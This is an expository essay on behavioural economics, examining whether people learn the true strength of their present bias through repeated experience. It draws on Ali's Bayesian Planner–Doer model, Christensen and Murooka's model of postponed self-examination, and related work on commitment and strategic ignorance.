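# Whether people learn their own present bias from experience

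## Present bias and what a person can believe about it

Present bias is the tendency to give immediate costs and benefits extra weight, so that people choose differently in the moment than they had planned. A person who decides on Sunday to go to the gym three times that week may prefer to stay at home when Monday evening comes. Economists have modeled such reversals formally since the 1950s. These models also need an assumption about what people believe about their future self-control. Some people foresee their lapses, but many foresee only some of them or none, and they sign up for memberships and postpone work because they expect to have more self-control than they will.

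It is puzzling that this optimism lasts, because a person who breaks a plan every week gets new evidence every week that their optimism is wrong. Yet O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, point out that people do seem to predict "hundreds of times" that they will start a diet or quit smoking tomorrow. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, list why people do not learn to anticipate such behaviour as one of the field's open questions. They also report an experiment by Fedyk in which participants forecast other people's procrastination much more accurately than their own, so a general ignorance of self-control problems cannot be the whole explanation. The question is whether repeated experience corrects the mistaken belief, and what prevents this if it does not.

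### The quasi-hyperbolic model

The usual description of present bias is the quasi-hyperbolic model. Phelps and Pollak devised it in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next, and Laibson later applied it to a single person. Someone choosing today maximises

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is the pleasure or displeasure of today, u₁ that of tomorrow, and so on. The factor δ (delta) is ordinary impatience. It shrinks each further day by the same proportion, and over a few days it is close enough to 1 to ignore. The factor β (beta) is the weight a person actually puts on everything later than now. A β of 1 means no present bias, and a lower β means more. The estimates that Ericson and Laibson collect vary a good deal, from about 0.5 for squirts of juice offered to thirsty volunteers to 0.89 for tedious work.

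Suppose a person with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 has a task that takes 8 units of effort on the day they do it and brings a benefit of 10 units the day after. The day before, the effort and the benefit both lie in the future, so β discounts both. The task looks worth 0.7 × (10 − 8) = 1.4, and the person wants to do it tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, the effort is immediate and keeps its full weight, while the benefit is still discounted. The task now looks worth −8 + 0.7 × 10 = −1, so the person would rather skip it, although the task hasn't changed. If the task can wait, then each morning doing it today looks worth −1 and doing it tomorrow looks worth 1.4, so a person who expects to do it tomorrow puts it off for as long as that expectation lasts.

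A person's expectation about their future choices depends on β̂ (beta-hat), the β they believe will govern those choices. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) introduced β̂ to describe cases between two extremes that earlier writers had used. A naive person has β̂ = 1 and expects to have no present bias in the future. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β and knows exactly how strong their bias will be. A partially naive person has a β̂ between β and 1, so they know they will be present-biased but underestimate how strongly. The degree of naivety is β̂ − β.

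In the example, a person whose β̂ is above 0.8 predicts that they will do the task, because β̂ × 10 is then more than 8. Someone with β̂ = 0.9 therefore predicts wrongly, while someone with β̂ = 0.75 predicts correctly even though they are still naive.

A single yes-or-no task can hide naivety in this way, but a task whose cost varies reveals it. Suppose that the benefit stays at 10 and that the cost on any day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The cost never exceeds the benefit, so in advance the person would like to do the task every day, but they do it only when the cost is below 7, which is on 70% of days. With β̂ = 0.9, they predict that they will do it on 90% of days. The difference of 20 percentage points is the forecast gap. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, treat what people want to do, what they expect to do and what they do as the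 whole empirical content of such models.

### What experience could change

Experience could close the forecast gap by changing β itself. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) supposed that most people are born overweighting the near future and are then trained by parents and social pressure. He thought this training changes the preference itself in some people but teaches others only to plan consistently, so that their original preference survives and occasionally leads to binges and extravagances.

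Experience could instead bring β̂ down to β. In the example, the person would then predict doing the task on 70% of days and would still do it that often, because their choice in the moment depends only on β. A correct belief helps them make better arrangements beforehand.

A person's forecast can also improve while their belief about their self-control stays wrong. Someone who kept β̂ at 0.9 but came to think that the cost of the task ranged up to about 12.9 instead of 10 would also correctly predict 70%. They would then be too optimistic again about the next task whose costs they knew. Some experimenters have seen forecasts improve after a single round, but better forecasts alone do not show whether people changed their beliefs about their self-control or about the cost of the task.

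The standard models cannot show whether people learn their own present bias, because they assume that β̂ is constant. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) compared people who are always naive with people who are always sophisticated. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's next model, published as an article in 2001, a partially naive person is completely certain of a wrong β̂, and evidence cannot change a belief held with certainty. They wrote in a footnote that it was central to their analysis that the person either does not fully learn, or recognises the problem in general but still underestimates it in each case.

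Ali (2011), in *Learning Self-Control*, objected that such a person might see the belief contradicted in every period, and that ruling out revision in effect assumes the person gets no feedback. His own model lets the belief change with experience. Strotz, in the earliest work on the subject, had already written that a person who finds himself continually repudiating his past plans "may learn to distrust his future behaviour", though he did not say how often this happens.

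### Three ways to measure naivety

The most direct method is to ask people what they will do and then watch what they do. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, had 100 participants choose, over seven weeks, how many dull transcription tasks to do at various wages. Participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was in the future, which gives a β of 0.83, and they predicted little of this drop. In an online experiment, Cerrone and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap between predictions and choices. Participants predicted they would choose 10% fewer tasks and chose 14% fewer.

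The method is weak because people also make wrong forecasts for other reasons. Ericson and Laibson describe a study by Wong in which students predicted that they would start revising about two and a half days later than was ideal, and then started about two days after that. The predicted delay looks like awareness of a self-control problem, and the further delay looks like naivety about its size. But the students may have expected more free time than they got, or forgotten to start.

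A second method measures what people will pay for an incentive beyond the money they expect to earn from it. Carrera and colleagues used it with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Suppose a member forecasts 8 visits over four weeks, or 9 with a reward of a dollar a visit. A member who foresees no present bias should value the reward at about $8.50: a dollar for each of the first 8 visits, and about half a dollar for the ninth, because that visit takes effort that was not worth making without the reward. A member who foresees present bias should pay more, because the reward will help them make visits that they already want to make but might otherwise skip.

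The extra amount is roughly (1 − β̂) times the full value of the additional visits. With Carrera and colleagues' average estimates of 0.84 for β̂ and $9.66 for the long-run benefit of a visit, it is about $1.63 in this example. The payment can be used to estimate only β̂, and only if people value small sums of money at face value. Measuring naivety also requires β. The researchers estimated it at 0.55 from actual attendance, which means that members were aware of their present bias but greatly underestimated it.

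The third measure is demand for commitment, meaning an arrangement made in advance that removes or penalises later options. In the first example above, where the task costs 8, a sophisticated person would welcome an immediate fine of 2 for skipping it. Skipping would then be worth −2 and doing the task −1, so they would do the task and avoid the fine. A naive person sees no need for the fine. Researchers have therefore often taken demand for commitment as a sign of sophistication and its absence as a sign of naivety. This is the weakest of the three measures because both inferences fail.

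People who fully understand their present bias may still refuse commitment, because it leaves them worse off when circumstances change. Strotz gave uncertainty as the reason people do not bind themselves more often. Laibson (2015, *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*) found in a calibrated model that the drawbacks of commitment often outweigh its perceived benefits. Carrera and colleagues worked out a simple case in which people make one decision and all costs within a range are equally likely. In that case, if the cost of going to the gym exceeds the benefit at least a fifth of the time, nobody with a β̂ of 0.8 or more wants any commitment.

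Accepting a commitment also does not show that a person has judged their present bias correctly. Someone with β = 0.7 who believes it is 0.75 (β̂ = 0.75) would calculate that a fine of 0.6 was enough to make them do the task. It would take a fine of more than 1, so they would skip the task and pay. Something similar may have happened to the savers in John's *When Commitment Fails*, who chose their own savings plans and default penalties. Of these savers, 55% defaulted. Behaviour that looks like commitment may also not be commitment at all. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, people who keep buying snacks in small packets at a higher price may be rationing themselves, or they may believe each time that they will not want much.

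Mistakes can also inflate the apparent demand for commitment contracts. If 5% of people really want a contract and everyone makes the wrong choice one time in ten, 14% will sign. Carrera and colleagues tested for this by offering gym members a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they came at least 12 times in four weeks. About half took the conditional offer, supposedly a sign that they were aware of their present bias. But between 27% and 34% also accepted contracts that paid only if they came less often than some threshold, which is hard to explain as self-control. By the researchers' later count, about half of those who had signed up to exercise more also signed up to exercise less. When the researchers told members about their past attendance and about the general tendency to overestimate it, average β̂ fell from 0.86 to 0.78, indicating greater awareness of present bias, yet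 fewer people took the contracts to exercise more.

### Why a value learner needs the belief

A value learner is a system that infers what a person values from the person's choices and statements. It needs an observation model, an assumption about how values, biases and beliefs produce those choices. This assumption matters a great deal when the person may have present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a person who gains weight from eating potato chips. She may have a harmful self-control problem, or she may enjoy the chips enough to accept the weight. Both explanations fit her behaviour, but only the first implies that she eats too many.

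The task with varying costs shows that knowing people are present-biased is not enough to tell such accounts apart. From the range of costs and the fact that the person does the task on 70% of days, a value learner can infer that β times the benefit is 7. The benefit might be 7 with no present bias, or 10 with a β of 0.7. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that a person's welfare should be judged by long-run preferences, those with β set to 1, and by that standard the learner's target is 10. The person's forecast of 90% implies that β̂ times the benefit is 9. If the learner assumes that the person is fully naive, it will estimate the benefit at 9. If it assumes that β̂ is 0.9, it will estimate 10. If it assumes that the person is sophisticated, so that β̂ equals β, it cannot fit both observations, because 7 would have to equal 9.

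Real contracts raise the same difficulty. Ericson and Laibson cite a study by DellaVigna and Malmendier of gym members who chose a flat fee that worked out at $17 per expected visit, when they could have paid $10 each time. If these members forecast their attendance correctly, they must have valued something about the flat fee, perhaps the push it gave them to go. If they were naive, they expected to go more often than they did.

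So far we have treated β̂ as fixed. Suppose that after some months the person's forecast drops from 90% to 80%, but they still do the task on 70% of days. A learner that holds β̂ at 0.9 will estimate that the benefit has fallen from 10 to about 8.9, meaning the person now cares less about the task. If the learner lets β̂ change, it can keep the benefit at 10 and infer that the person has become less naive.

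## The case that experience corrects the belief

Ali makes the fullest argument that people come to know their own present bias. In his model, people revise their beliefs about their self-control after every choice. Those who overrate their self-control eventually stop leaving themselves free to lapse, but those who underrate it can keep restricting their own future choices forever.

### The Planner and the Doer

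Ali divides a person into a Planner, who takes the long view and decides in advance which options will be available, and a short-sighted Doer, who chooses among them. In his example, the Planner books a table either at a restaurant that serves only fish or at one that also serves steak, and the Doer orders. Fish is usually better for the person's health, but on some evenings steak would be worth it even by the Planner's standards, and the Planner cannot tell which evenings when booking. Whether the longer menu is better therefore depends on whether the Doer can mostly resist steak.

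The Planner does not know how well the Doer resists temptation. A fixed number θ (theta) between 0 and 1 measures this and plays the same role as β in the quasi-hyperbolic model. If a task has benefit b, the Planner wants it done whenever the cost is below b, but the Doer does it only when the cost is below θb. The Planner starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities on evidence using Bayes' rule. Dinner at the fish restaurant provides no evidence about θ, because any Doer would have eaten fish there.

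Suppose a daily task has a benefit of 0.7 and a cost that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The Doer is either a good type with θ = 0.8 or a bad type with θ = 0.2. The Planner can commit to doing the task every day or leave the Doer free to skip it.

| Arrangement | Share of days the task gets done | Average cost on those days | Average value per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 100% | 0.50 | 0.200 |
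| Freedom, good type | 56% | 0.28 | 0.235 |
| Freedom, bad type | 14% | 0.07 | 0.088 |
| The Planner's ideal | 70% | 0.35 | 0.245 |

Freedom is better than commitment with the good type, who skips the task only on days when it is more burdensome, but much worse with the bad type, who also skips it on many days when it was well worth doing.

If the Planner gives the good type a probability of 0.8, freedom is worth about 0.206 on average, slightly more than commitment, so the Planner leaves the Doer free. A Planner who ignores the future value of learning will keep leaving the Doer free until the probability falls below about 0.76.

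### Why optimism ends and pessimism can last

Every day of freedom gives the Planner some evidence. The good type does the task four times as often as the bad type, so each day the task gets done multiplies the odds that the Doer is the good type by four. Each skipped day roughly halves them. If the Doer is in fact the bad type, the task will get done on about 14 of 100 days of freedom and skipped on the other 86, and the odds will collapse. They cannot settle before then, because each further day moves them again. Ali proves that if the Doer is the bad type, the Planner eventually commits with probability 1, however optimistic the starting belief, as long as that belief gave the bad type some chance. In this example, the Planner takes less than two days on average to commit.

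An optimistic Planner leaves the Doer free and so sees evidence that can correct the optimism, but a pessimistic Planner commits and learns nothing more. Suppose that the Doer is the good type. With probability 0.44, the cost on the first day is above 0.56 and the Doer skips the task. The Planner would have approved of most of these skips, since the cost exceeds the benefit on 30% of days, but the Planner sees only that the task did not get done. The probability of the good type falls from 0.8 to 0.67, and the Planner commits. The task then gets done every day whatever θ is, so nothing can raise the probability again. Good types who pass the first trial can still be unlucky later, and altogether about 52% of good types end up permanently committed, losing 0.035 a day compared with freedom.

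The theorem is about what people eventually do, and their beliefs may stay wrong. A bad type who skips the first day also ends up committed, while still assigning a probability of 0.67 to being good. That Planner expects θ to be about 0.60 when it is really 0.2. Commitment is the right choice for this person, who is still far too optimistic and has stopped collecting evidence. Ali calls learning "adequate" when the person does as well as someone who knew θ, and he notes that this does not require identifying θ. The belief itself converges on the truth only for people who keep some freedom. In terms of the quasi-hyperbolic model, he shows that people eventually arrange their lives as if β̂ equalled β, but not that the two become equal.

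The same asymmetry appears in beliefs about ability. In Hestermann and Le Yaouanq's model in *Experimentation with Self-Serving Attribution Biases* (2021), overconfident people blame their surroundings for their failures, try new surroundings and so gradually revise their opinion of themselves, while underconfident people can stay underconfident. *Underconfidence and the low-experimentation trap*, by Tyack, Arouna and colleagues, provides some field evidence that such beliefs affect how much people experiment. Among 1,957 West African farmers, errors in confidence strongly predicted demand for trying out drought-resistant crops. But this evidence is about confidence in one's ability, and it bears on self-control only by analogy.

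Ali supports the idea of lasting pessimism about self-control more by analogy than with evidence. He cites psychologists who trace some obsessions, compulsions and rigid habits to people's false belief that they would otherwise lose control. He also proposes a test. If a temporary subsidy leads a fully committed person to try a different arrangement, and their choices stay different after it ends, then they had not learned enough before. He thinks addiction treatment may work this way, since temporary subsidies for it seem to have effects that outlast them.

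Most field evidence on self-control shows the opposite error, with people too optimistic about their own behavior. They pay for gym visits they don't make, and they choose credit cards with low introductory rates when a higher but longer-lasting rate might have cost them less. Ali suggests that these people may be new to the situation. They might start out too optimistic because, for example, optimism is pleasant or motivating, and a market that constantly takes in new customers will always contain people who have not yet learned. This explanation is plausible for a first gym membership, but less plausible for someone who has been putting off a diet for twenty years.

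### What patience changes

The 52% figure assumes the Planner considers only today. A Planner who looks ahead will sometimes accept a worse day to get evidence about the Doer. At a probability of 0.67, a day of freedom is worth 0.187, or 0.013 less than commitment. But if the Doer does the task that day, the probability rises to 0.89, and freedom is worth 0.019 more than commitment each day after that. Because the loss is small and the benefit lasts, even a Planner who valued tomorrow at only 62% of today would give the Doer another chance after the first skipped day.

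With δ = 0.99 from one day to the next, the Planner commits only when the probability of the good type falls below about 0.10. If that probability starts at 0.8, it takes six skipped days in a row to fall that far. The share of good types who end up permanently committed drops from 52% to about 2%. Ali proves more generally that, whatever commitments are available, the outcome approaches what full knowledge of θ would give as the Planner approaches perfect patience.

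Lasting pessimism should therefore be rare for tasks that come up daily, because people discount the next trial only a little. It is more likely when trials are years apart, or when people do not expect to learn from them. Such low expectations may be common. *Learning about One's Self* (Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants drew about the right lesson from their own behaviour but had expected to learn far less than they did. A patient Planner who expected to learn nothing would see no reason to give anything up for evidence, and would commit as early as an impatient one.

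Patience also makes learning harder to observe, because a patient Planner tolerates many lapses and so can look naive. DellaVigna and Malmendier interpreted gym members' slowness to cancel unused memberships as a sign of partial naivety. Ali replies that the members in their sample were first-time customers, who might have kept the membership to find out whether they would use it. Delay is consistent with both explanations, but forecasts can help distinguish them, because a naive person tends to overestimate their attendance, while a patient person who is still experimenting has no reason to do so on average. Other researchers have found such overestimates among gym members, which suggests that patience is at most part of the explanation.

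### Commitments that leave room to learn

The trap in the example exists because the Planner must choose between complete freedom and none. Many real commitments lie in between. Ali considers a bond in which the Planner pays a sum in advance and gets a prize x back on any day the Doer does the task. The Doer then does it whenever the cost is below θb + x. If the prize is (1 − θ)b, this threshold equals b, so the Doer does the task exactly when the Planner wants it done.

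The right prize is 0.14 for the good type and 0.56 for the bad type. A fair advance payment is 70% of the prize, because the Doer will earn it on 70% of days. For either type the average value is 0.245 a day, more than the 0.2 from full commitment. So even a Planner who is nearly certain of having a bad type will prefer a bond to removing the choice, and will keep getting evidence. With a prize of 0.56, a bad type skips 30% of days but a good type never skips. A bad type would go ten days without a skip less than 3% of the time, so a Planner who had mistaken a good type for a bad one would soon notice.

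Optimists also learn from bonds. A Planner who thinks the Doer is the good type sets the prize at 0.14 and expects success on 70% of days. If the Doer is actually the bad type, the task gets done on only 28% of days. The savers in John's study who defaulted on their own plans got similar evidence. In Ali's framework, people learn from such failures that they need a stronger commitment.

Ali's main theorem states when learning is certain to succeed. For some values of θ, even a Planner who knew θ would leave the Doer no choice. Ali's condition, *full commitment distinguishability*, requires that the Planner can bind such a Doer completely with a commitment that would still leave some choice to a Doer who should have it. Let Ĉ(θ) be the set of commitments that make type θ always take the action the Planner would pick if a single action had to serve for every occasion. The condition holds if,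 for almost every type θ̂ that an informed Planner would bind completely and every type θ that such a Planner would not, Ĉ(θ̂) contains some commitment that Ĉ(θ) does not.

Such an arrangement lets the Planner experiment without losing anything, because it still provides complete commitment if the Doer needs it. Any other Doer will eventually use the remaining choice, and how often it does so will reveal θ. Learning is therefore adequate when the condition holds, for every degree of patience and from every starting belief that gives all possible values of θ some weight. When the condition fails, in the settings Ali analyses, there are always some starting beliefs from which an imperfectly patient Planner may never learn. The daily task without a bond fails the condition, because the only way to bind the bad type is to remove the option of skipping, which binds the good type completely too.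 The task with a bond meets it trivially, because an informed Planner would not bind anyone completely.

A wider choice of commitments can make it harder for the Planner to learn which one is best. In one of Ali's examples, the benefit is 0.75, θ lies somewhere between 0 and 0.5, and the Planner can add a strong incentive of 0.75. Doers with θ of at least 1/3 then do the task every day, which is the best the Planner can achieve with them. Doers with lower θ sometimes skip it, which reveals that their θ is lower. Suppose the Planner can also choose a weak incentive of 3/16. This is better for Doers with θ above 5/12, because it lets them skip the days when the task is hardest. But under the strong incentive, these Doers behave exactly like those with θ between 1/3 and 5/12, for whom the strong incentive is still best. The Planner can tell the two groups apart only by risking the weak incentive,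 and an impatient Planner may never do so.

The main application is saving. The Planner can put part of the person's wealth into illiquid assets, such as a retirement account with penalties for early withdrawal. The Doer then decides how much of the rest to spend, and spends more when needs are pressing. The illiquid assets set a minimum for saving, and the Doer can save more.

Ali shows that this setting meets his condition. Some Doers are so tempted that they would always spend at least as much as the Planner would allow under a completely fixed budget. For them the best arrangement is to leave exactly that amount liquid, and they will spend all of it every time. A Doer with more self-control, facing the same limit, will sometimes leave money unspent, and the Planner then learns that a looser limit would be better. The Planner can learn this from the spending alone, without knowing how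 pressing the needs were. In the long run the person therefore holds the same share of wealth in illiquid assets as someone who could forecast their temptations perfectly. Ali takes this to justify the common assumption that savers are sophisticated. However, the person may lose a good deal of money before reaching that point, and the proof puts no limit on how long it takes.

The closest field evidence is a 13-month experiment with data-entry workers in India, reported in Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan's *Self-Control at Work* (2015). On randomly chosen days, workers could set themselves a target. They earned the usual rate per field entered if they reached it and half that rate if they missed it. This contract never pays more than the ordinary one, so workers have a reason to choose it only if they want the pressure. The researchers gauged each worker's self-control problem by how much more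 they produced on paydays, when the reward was close.

At first, many workers experimented with the targets. After two months, workers with large payday effects chose targets 20 percentage points more often than workers with small ones. The payday effects did not change with experience. This is the pattern to expect if β̂ moves towards β while β stays the same, because the workers still had their self-control problems but had found out whether targets helped. But the choice of contract alone cannot show that this is what they learned. A slow network or a long commute could make a worker miss a target, so the workers may have been learning how risky the contracts were. In line with this, workers with small payday effects became 12 percentage points less likely to choose a target after missing one, while those with large payday effects did not.

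### What the argument assumes

Ali's theorems describe what happens after an unlimited number of trials, and the example with θ at 0.2 or 0.8 makes learning look faster than it would usually be. Suppose a person's θ is 0.7, but they start with odds of four to one that it is 0.8. They expected to do the task on 56% of days, but they do it on 49%. The odds would take roughly 280 days of freedom, on average, to reach four to one in favor of 0.7. Even someone who reasons perfectly can therefore remain slightly wrong about their self-control despite a good deal of experience.

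People should correct larger errors sooner. In the same example, a person whose θ matched the average β of Carrera and colleagues' gym members (0.55), and who started with four-to-one odds in favor of their average β̂ (0.84), would need only about 33 days. The comparison is rough, because the costs of going to a gym are not uniform and members do not face exactly this choice. But these members already had a record of attendance, and their forecasts were still much too high. Either they learned much more slowly than Bayes' rule implies or one of the other assumptions was wrong for them.

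The model requires the Planner to remember what the Doer did. Ali's results hold even if the Planner never learns what the task cost on any past day, provided that the Planner knows how costs are distributed. Forgetting the lapses themselves does more damage. Over 100 days, a bad type does the task 14 times and skips it 86 times. If the Planner remembered all 14 successes but forgot at least 58 of the skipped days, and took the remembered days for the whole record, the evidence would appear to favour the good type. In the gym example, forgetting about a third of the skipped days would be enough.

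The Planner must also have assigned the truth some probability at the start, unlike the partially naive person in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model. Ali shows that this matters for pessimists as well. A person who is certain that they have no self-control may bind themselves forever, even when better arrangements are available, because nothing they see under full commitment contradicts that belief. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) models people who rule out the truth about their own motives and then attribute their lapses to something else.

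Ali himself points out the most serious limitation. He notes that it is odd to assume that people are unsure of their self-control but know the exact payoffs of their choices, when someone new to a situation must usually learn both. He gives an example in which being unsure of both prevents learning entirely. To apply it to the daily task, suppose that the Planner is also unsure whether costs range from 0 to 1 or from 0.42 to 1.42. A good type facing the higher costs does the task when the cost is below 0.56, which is on 14% of days. A bad type facing the lower costs also does it on 14% of days, so the Planner cannot distinguish the two cases from any number of skipped days.

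The Planner's starting belief then permanently determines what it concludes. Suppose that it gave the good type a probability of 0.8, as before, and thought the two ranges of cost equally likely. If the truth is a bad type with low costs, the Planner will see the Doer skip 86% of days and will end up 80% sure that the Doer is a good type with high costs. In that case committing would be a mistake, since the task would cost 0.92 on average and bring only 0.7. So the Planner leaves the Doer free forever, although a Planner who knew either the costs or θ would commit. The main theorem rules out this lasting overoptimism.

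This exception depends on the Planner never getting any information about past costs. With even noisy information, the Planner eventually learns which range is the true one, and the theorem applies again. Ali concludes that when feedback about costs and benefits is delayed, people may commit too little for some time but not forever. How long this lasts will vary with the activity. A person finds out the same evening how unpleasant an hour of exercise was, but may wait years to find out how much good it did. Until then, they can explain missed sessions by believing that exercise isn't worth the trouble, and their attendance record won't show whether they are wrong.

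Finally, the Planner in this model updates its belief automatically from each day's evidence, without effort or a decision to think about it. In *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, Christensen and Murooka (2019) point out that Ali's positive result depends on both this automatic updating and a flexible means of commitment. They add that if people must set aside time to learn about themselves, a present-biased person may put that off too.

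## The case that people put off or avoid learning about themselves

Christensen and Murooka model people who put off learning about their own self-control. These people can learn exactly how much they have, but only by spending a day thinking about it and doing nothing else. Until they do, they keep the belief they started with, however often they lapse.

### Why people postpone the lesson

Christensen and Murooka describe naivety with a probability instead of a single β̂. A present-biased person assigns probability q to having no bias in the future and probability 1 − q to having their true bias. The higher q is, the more naive they are.

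In the paper's numerical example, the bias fades gradually as events get further away. The person weights costs and benefits t days away by 1/(1 + t/2), which is called hyperbolic discounting. The weights are 1 for today, 0.67 for tomorrow, 0.5 for the day after and 0.4 for the day after that. A task takes 1 unit of effort and brings slightly more than 1.5 units of benefit the next day.

| When the person does the task | Discounted effort | Discounted benefit | Value as seen today |
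|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.00 | 1.00 | just above 0 |
| Tomorrow | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.083 |
| The day after tomorrow | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.100 |

No later date looks better than the day after tomorrow. The person can do the task only after examining their self-control, perhaps because they need to know which version of the task will suit them.

Suppose q is 0.9 and any deadline is far off. If the person examines their self-control today, they expect with probability 0.9 to find no bias and do the task tomorrow, which looks worth 0.083. Otherwise they will find that they are biased and do the task at some date, which looks worth at most 0.1. Learning today is therefore worth at most 0.085. If they wait, they expect with probability 0.9 to learn tomorrow and do the task the day after. That chance alone is worth 0.09, so they wait. The next morning they have the same belief and repeat the calculation.

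Learning takes no effort in this example, but it brings an unpleasant task a day closer. The person also sees little risk in waiting, because they overestimate the chance that they will learn tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin had explained ordinary procrastination by the same overestimate, but the people in their model were certain of their false belief. Here the person assigns the truth some probability but still never gets round to checking.

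With these numbers, the person procrastinates whenever q is above 6/7. If there is a deadline, they examine their self-control on the second-to-last day and do the task on the last day. Without a deadline, they can wait forever, and if they are naive enough, that is the only possible outcome.

In a second version of the model, people can act before they have learned about themselves, but they may then choose the wrong task. Christensen and Murooka give the example of someone choosing between university and an apprenticeship. University would be best without present bias, but this person's present bias makes its immediate costs too high, so they would do better to start the apprenticeship now. Each year they think that they will probably be ready for university the next year, so they start neither.

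A person in this model becomes permanently sophisticated after one day of thinking, so two people with the same bias can hold very different beliefs about it. *Time-Inconsistency, Commitment, and Learning* (Christensen, 2018) uses this to explain how naive and sophisticated people can coexist. The model also implies that a person's belief will stay the same through many lapses and then change all at once, whereas the belief of Ali's Planner changes gradually.

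### What the result depends on

When learning takes no effort, the result requires a conflict over the timing of future tasks, as well as the usual conflict between today and later. The person in the table would rather do the task the day after tomorrow than tomorrow. This preference can't arise in the quasi-hyperbolic model, because β reduces the value of every future day equally. Suppose that β is 0.7 and that a task takes 6 units of effort and brings 10. Today, doing it tomorrow or the day after looks equally good, at 0.7 × (10 − 6) = 2.8. The person therefore loses nothing by learning today, while waiting carries a risk that the task will never get done. With q at 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52, so the person learns at once.

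But the procrastination can return if learning is slightly unpleasant. Suppose that looking honestly at one's record is as unpleasant as 0.8 units of effort. Learning today is then worth 2.8 − 0.8 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.9 × (2.8 − 0.7 × 0.8), or about 2.02, so the person waits. Christensen and Murooka mention the effort of recollection and damage to self-esteem as possible deterrents. Few people enjoy going over their failures, so the exact shape of discounting may not matter much in practice.

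The result also disappears if learning is free and people can commit themselves. Someone who could commit today to examining their self-control tomorrow would do so, because they would rather do the task at some point than never. But they would not pay much for the commitment. In the hyperbolic example, it is worth at most 0.01 to them, a tenth of the task's apparent value, because they think they are 90% likely to learn tomorrow without it. A small fee or a little paperwork could deter them.

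A more doubtful assumption is that people draw no conclusions from the delay itself. A person with no present bias would have examined their self-control on the first day. Anyone who has let a day go by, or who notices their own reluctance today, could therefore infer that they are biased. Christensen and Murooka rule out both inferences unless the person sets aside the day to think. That assumption is more plausible over a busy week than over many years.

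They cite evidence that people procrastinate on tasks, but none that people put off thinking about their self-control. Laboratory studies of learning are not a good test, because an experimenter who asks for a new forecast prompts the reflection that people may otherwise postpone. So although the participants in Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann's experiment drew about the right lesson from their own behaviour, this is not good evidence that belief revision needs no special effort. A better test would let some participants choose when to review their record, and check whether they kept planning to do it later. The model also predicts that some people would pay a little to avoid the review, even if they felt no threat to their self-esteem.

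### When it helps not to know

People can also have good reasons to avoid information. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) considers a present-biased person deciding whether to consume something that may harm them later. They can find out for free how harmful it is, but they sometimes stop before they know. For example, someone might avoid cigarettes because they think smoking may be extremely dangerous. If they learned that the danger was only moderate, they might later smoke more than they now want to, so they may prefer to stay unsure. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that whenever stopping early in this way is a possible outcome, it leaves the person better off at every date than learning everything would.

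*Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) applies the idea to beliefs about ability. Present-biased people give up too easily, and confidence in their ability helps counteract this. Suppose a task takes 3 units of effort and brings 10 if it succeeds, β is 0.7, and the person does not know which of three levels of ability they have.

| Ability | Probability | Chance of success | Long-run value of trying | Value in the moment |
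|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 20% | −1 | −1.6 |
| Middling | 0.4 | 40% | 1 | −0.2 |
| High | 0.4 | 80% | 5 | 2.6 |

Without more information, the person expects to succeed 52% of the time. Trying looks worth −3 + 0.7 × 5.2 = 0.64 in the moment, so they try, and the average long-run value is 2.2. If they find out their ability first, they try only if it is high, and the average falls to 2. They avoid a wasted attempt if their ability is low, but they also don't try if it is middling, even though they should. Middling ability is twice as likely as low ability.

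People do not always gain from ignorance in this model. Someone with too little confidence to try has nothing to lose from information and may seek it. Among people confident enough to try, those with more confidence have more to lose, so they are more inclined to refuse free information. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) derives a similar limit, that people who foresee a change in their preferences avoid information only if they expect to overreact to it strongly enough and with a high enough probability.

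Some experiments suggest that people do avoid learning about themselves. Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments in which people with fragile confidence chose to take performance-impairing drugs before an intelligence test, so that a bad score would reveal little about their ability. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment in which 58% of participants ignored free information about the calories in restaurant-style meals, and this led those at risk to eat significantly more. The paper interprets this ignorance as an excuse to overindulge, so ignorance seems to have weakened self-control in this case, whereas it strengthens self-control in Carrillo and Mariotti's model.

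Neither experiment was about people's knowledge of their own self-control, and the theory of useful ignorance does not explain naivety about it either. The sophisticated person in the example refuses information about their ability because they already know their β and can foresee being discouraged, and refusing makes them better off. The person who postpones learning about their self-control does so because they are naive, and may never complete a task they wanted to do.

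Christensen and Murooka describe one case in which ignorance of one's own self-control is useful. If people had to examine their self-control before doing something pleasant now but harmful later, they might refuse to examine it so that they couldn't indulge. But people seldom have to examine their self-control before indulging in something like a bag of crisps.

### Learning about the wrong thing

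The same example shows how naivety can lead people to seek information that harms them. Anyone with a β̂ above 0.75 would expect to try even if their ability turned out to be middling, so they would expect the information to raise the average value from 2.2 to 2.4. The information would actually lower that value to 2. A naive person would choose to learn their ability, although they needed to learn their β first.

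Christensen and Murooka use the term "misdirected learning" for a case in which someone unsure of both their ability and their self-control learns about their ability first, and then puts off learning about their self-control. This person would be better off not knowing their ability, because they would then have learned about their self-control promptly and done the task.

However, the stated conditions in their derivation cannot all hold at once. They require a person who would have examined their self-control immediately to start postponing this after learning that their ability is high. But good news about ability raises the expected benefit of the task, which makes doing it early more attractive. With the hyperbolic weights used above, the day after tomorrow looks better than tomorrow only if the benefit is less than 1.67 times the effort, so a person who already preferred tomorrow will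 prefer it even more strongly after good news. The example with three levels of ability avoids this problem but supports only half of the claim. It shows why a naive person would study their ability when they should not, but not whether they would also postpone studying their self-control.

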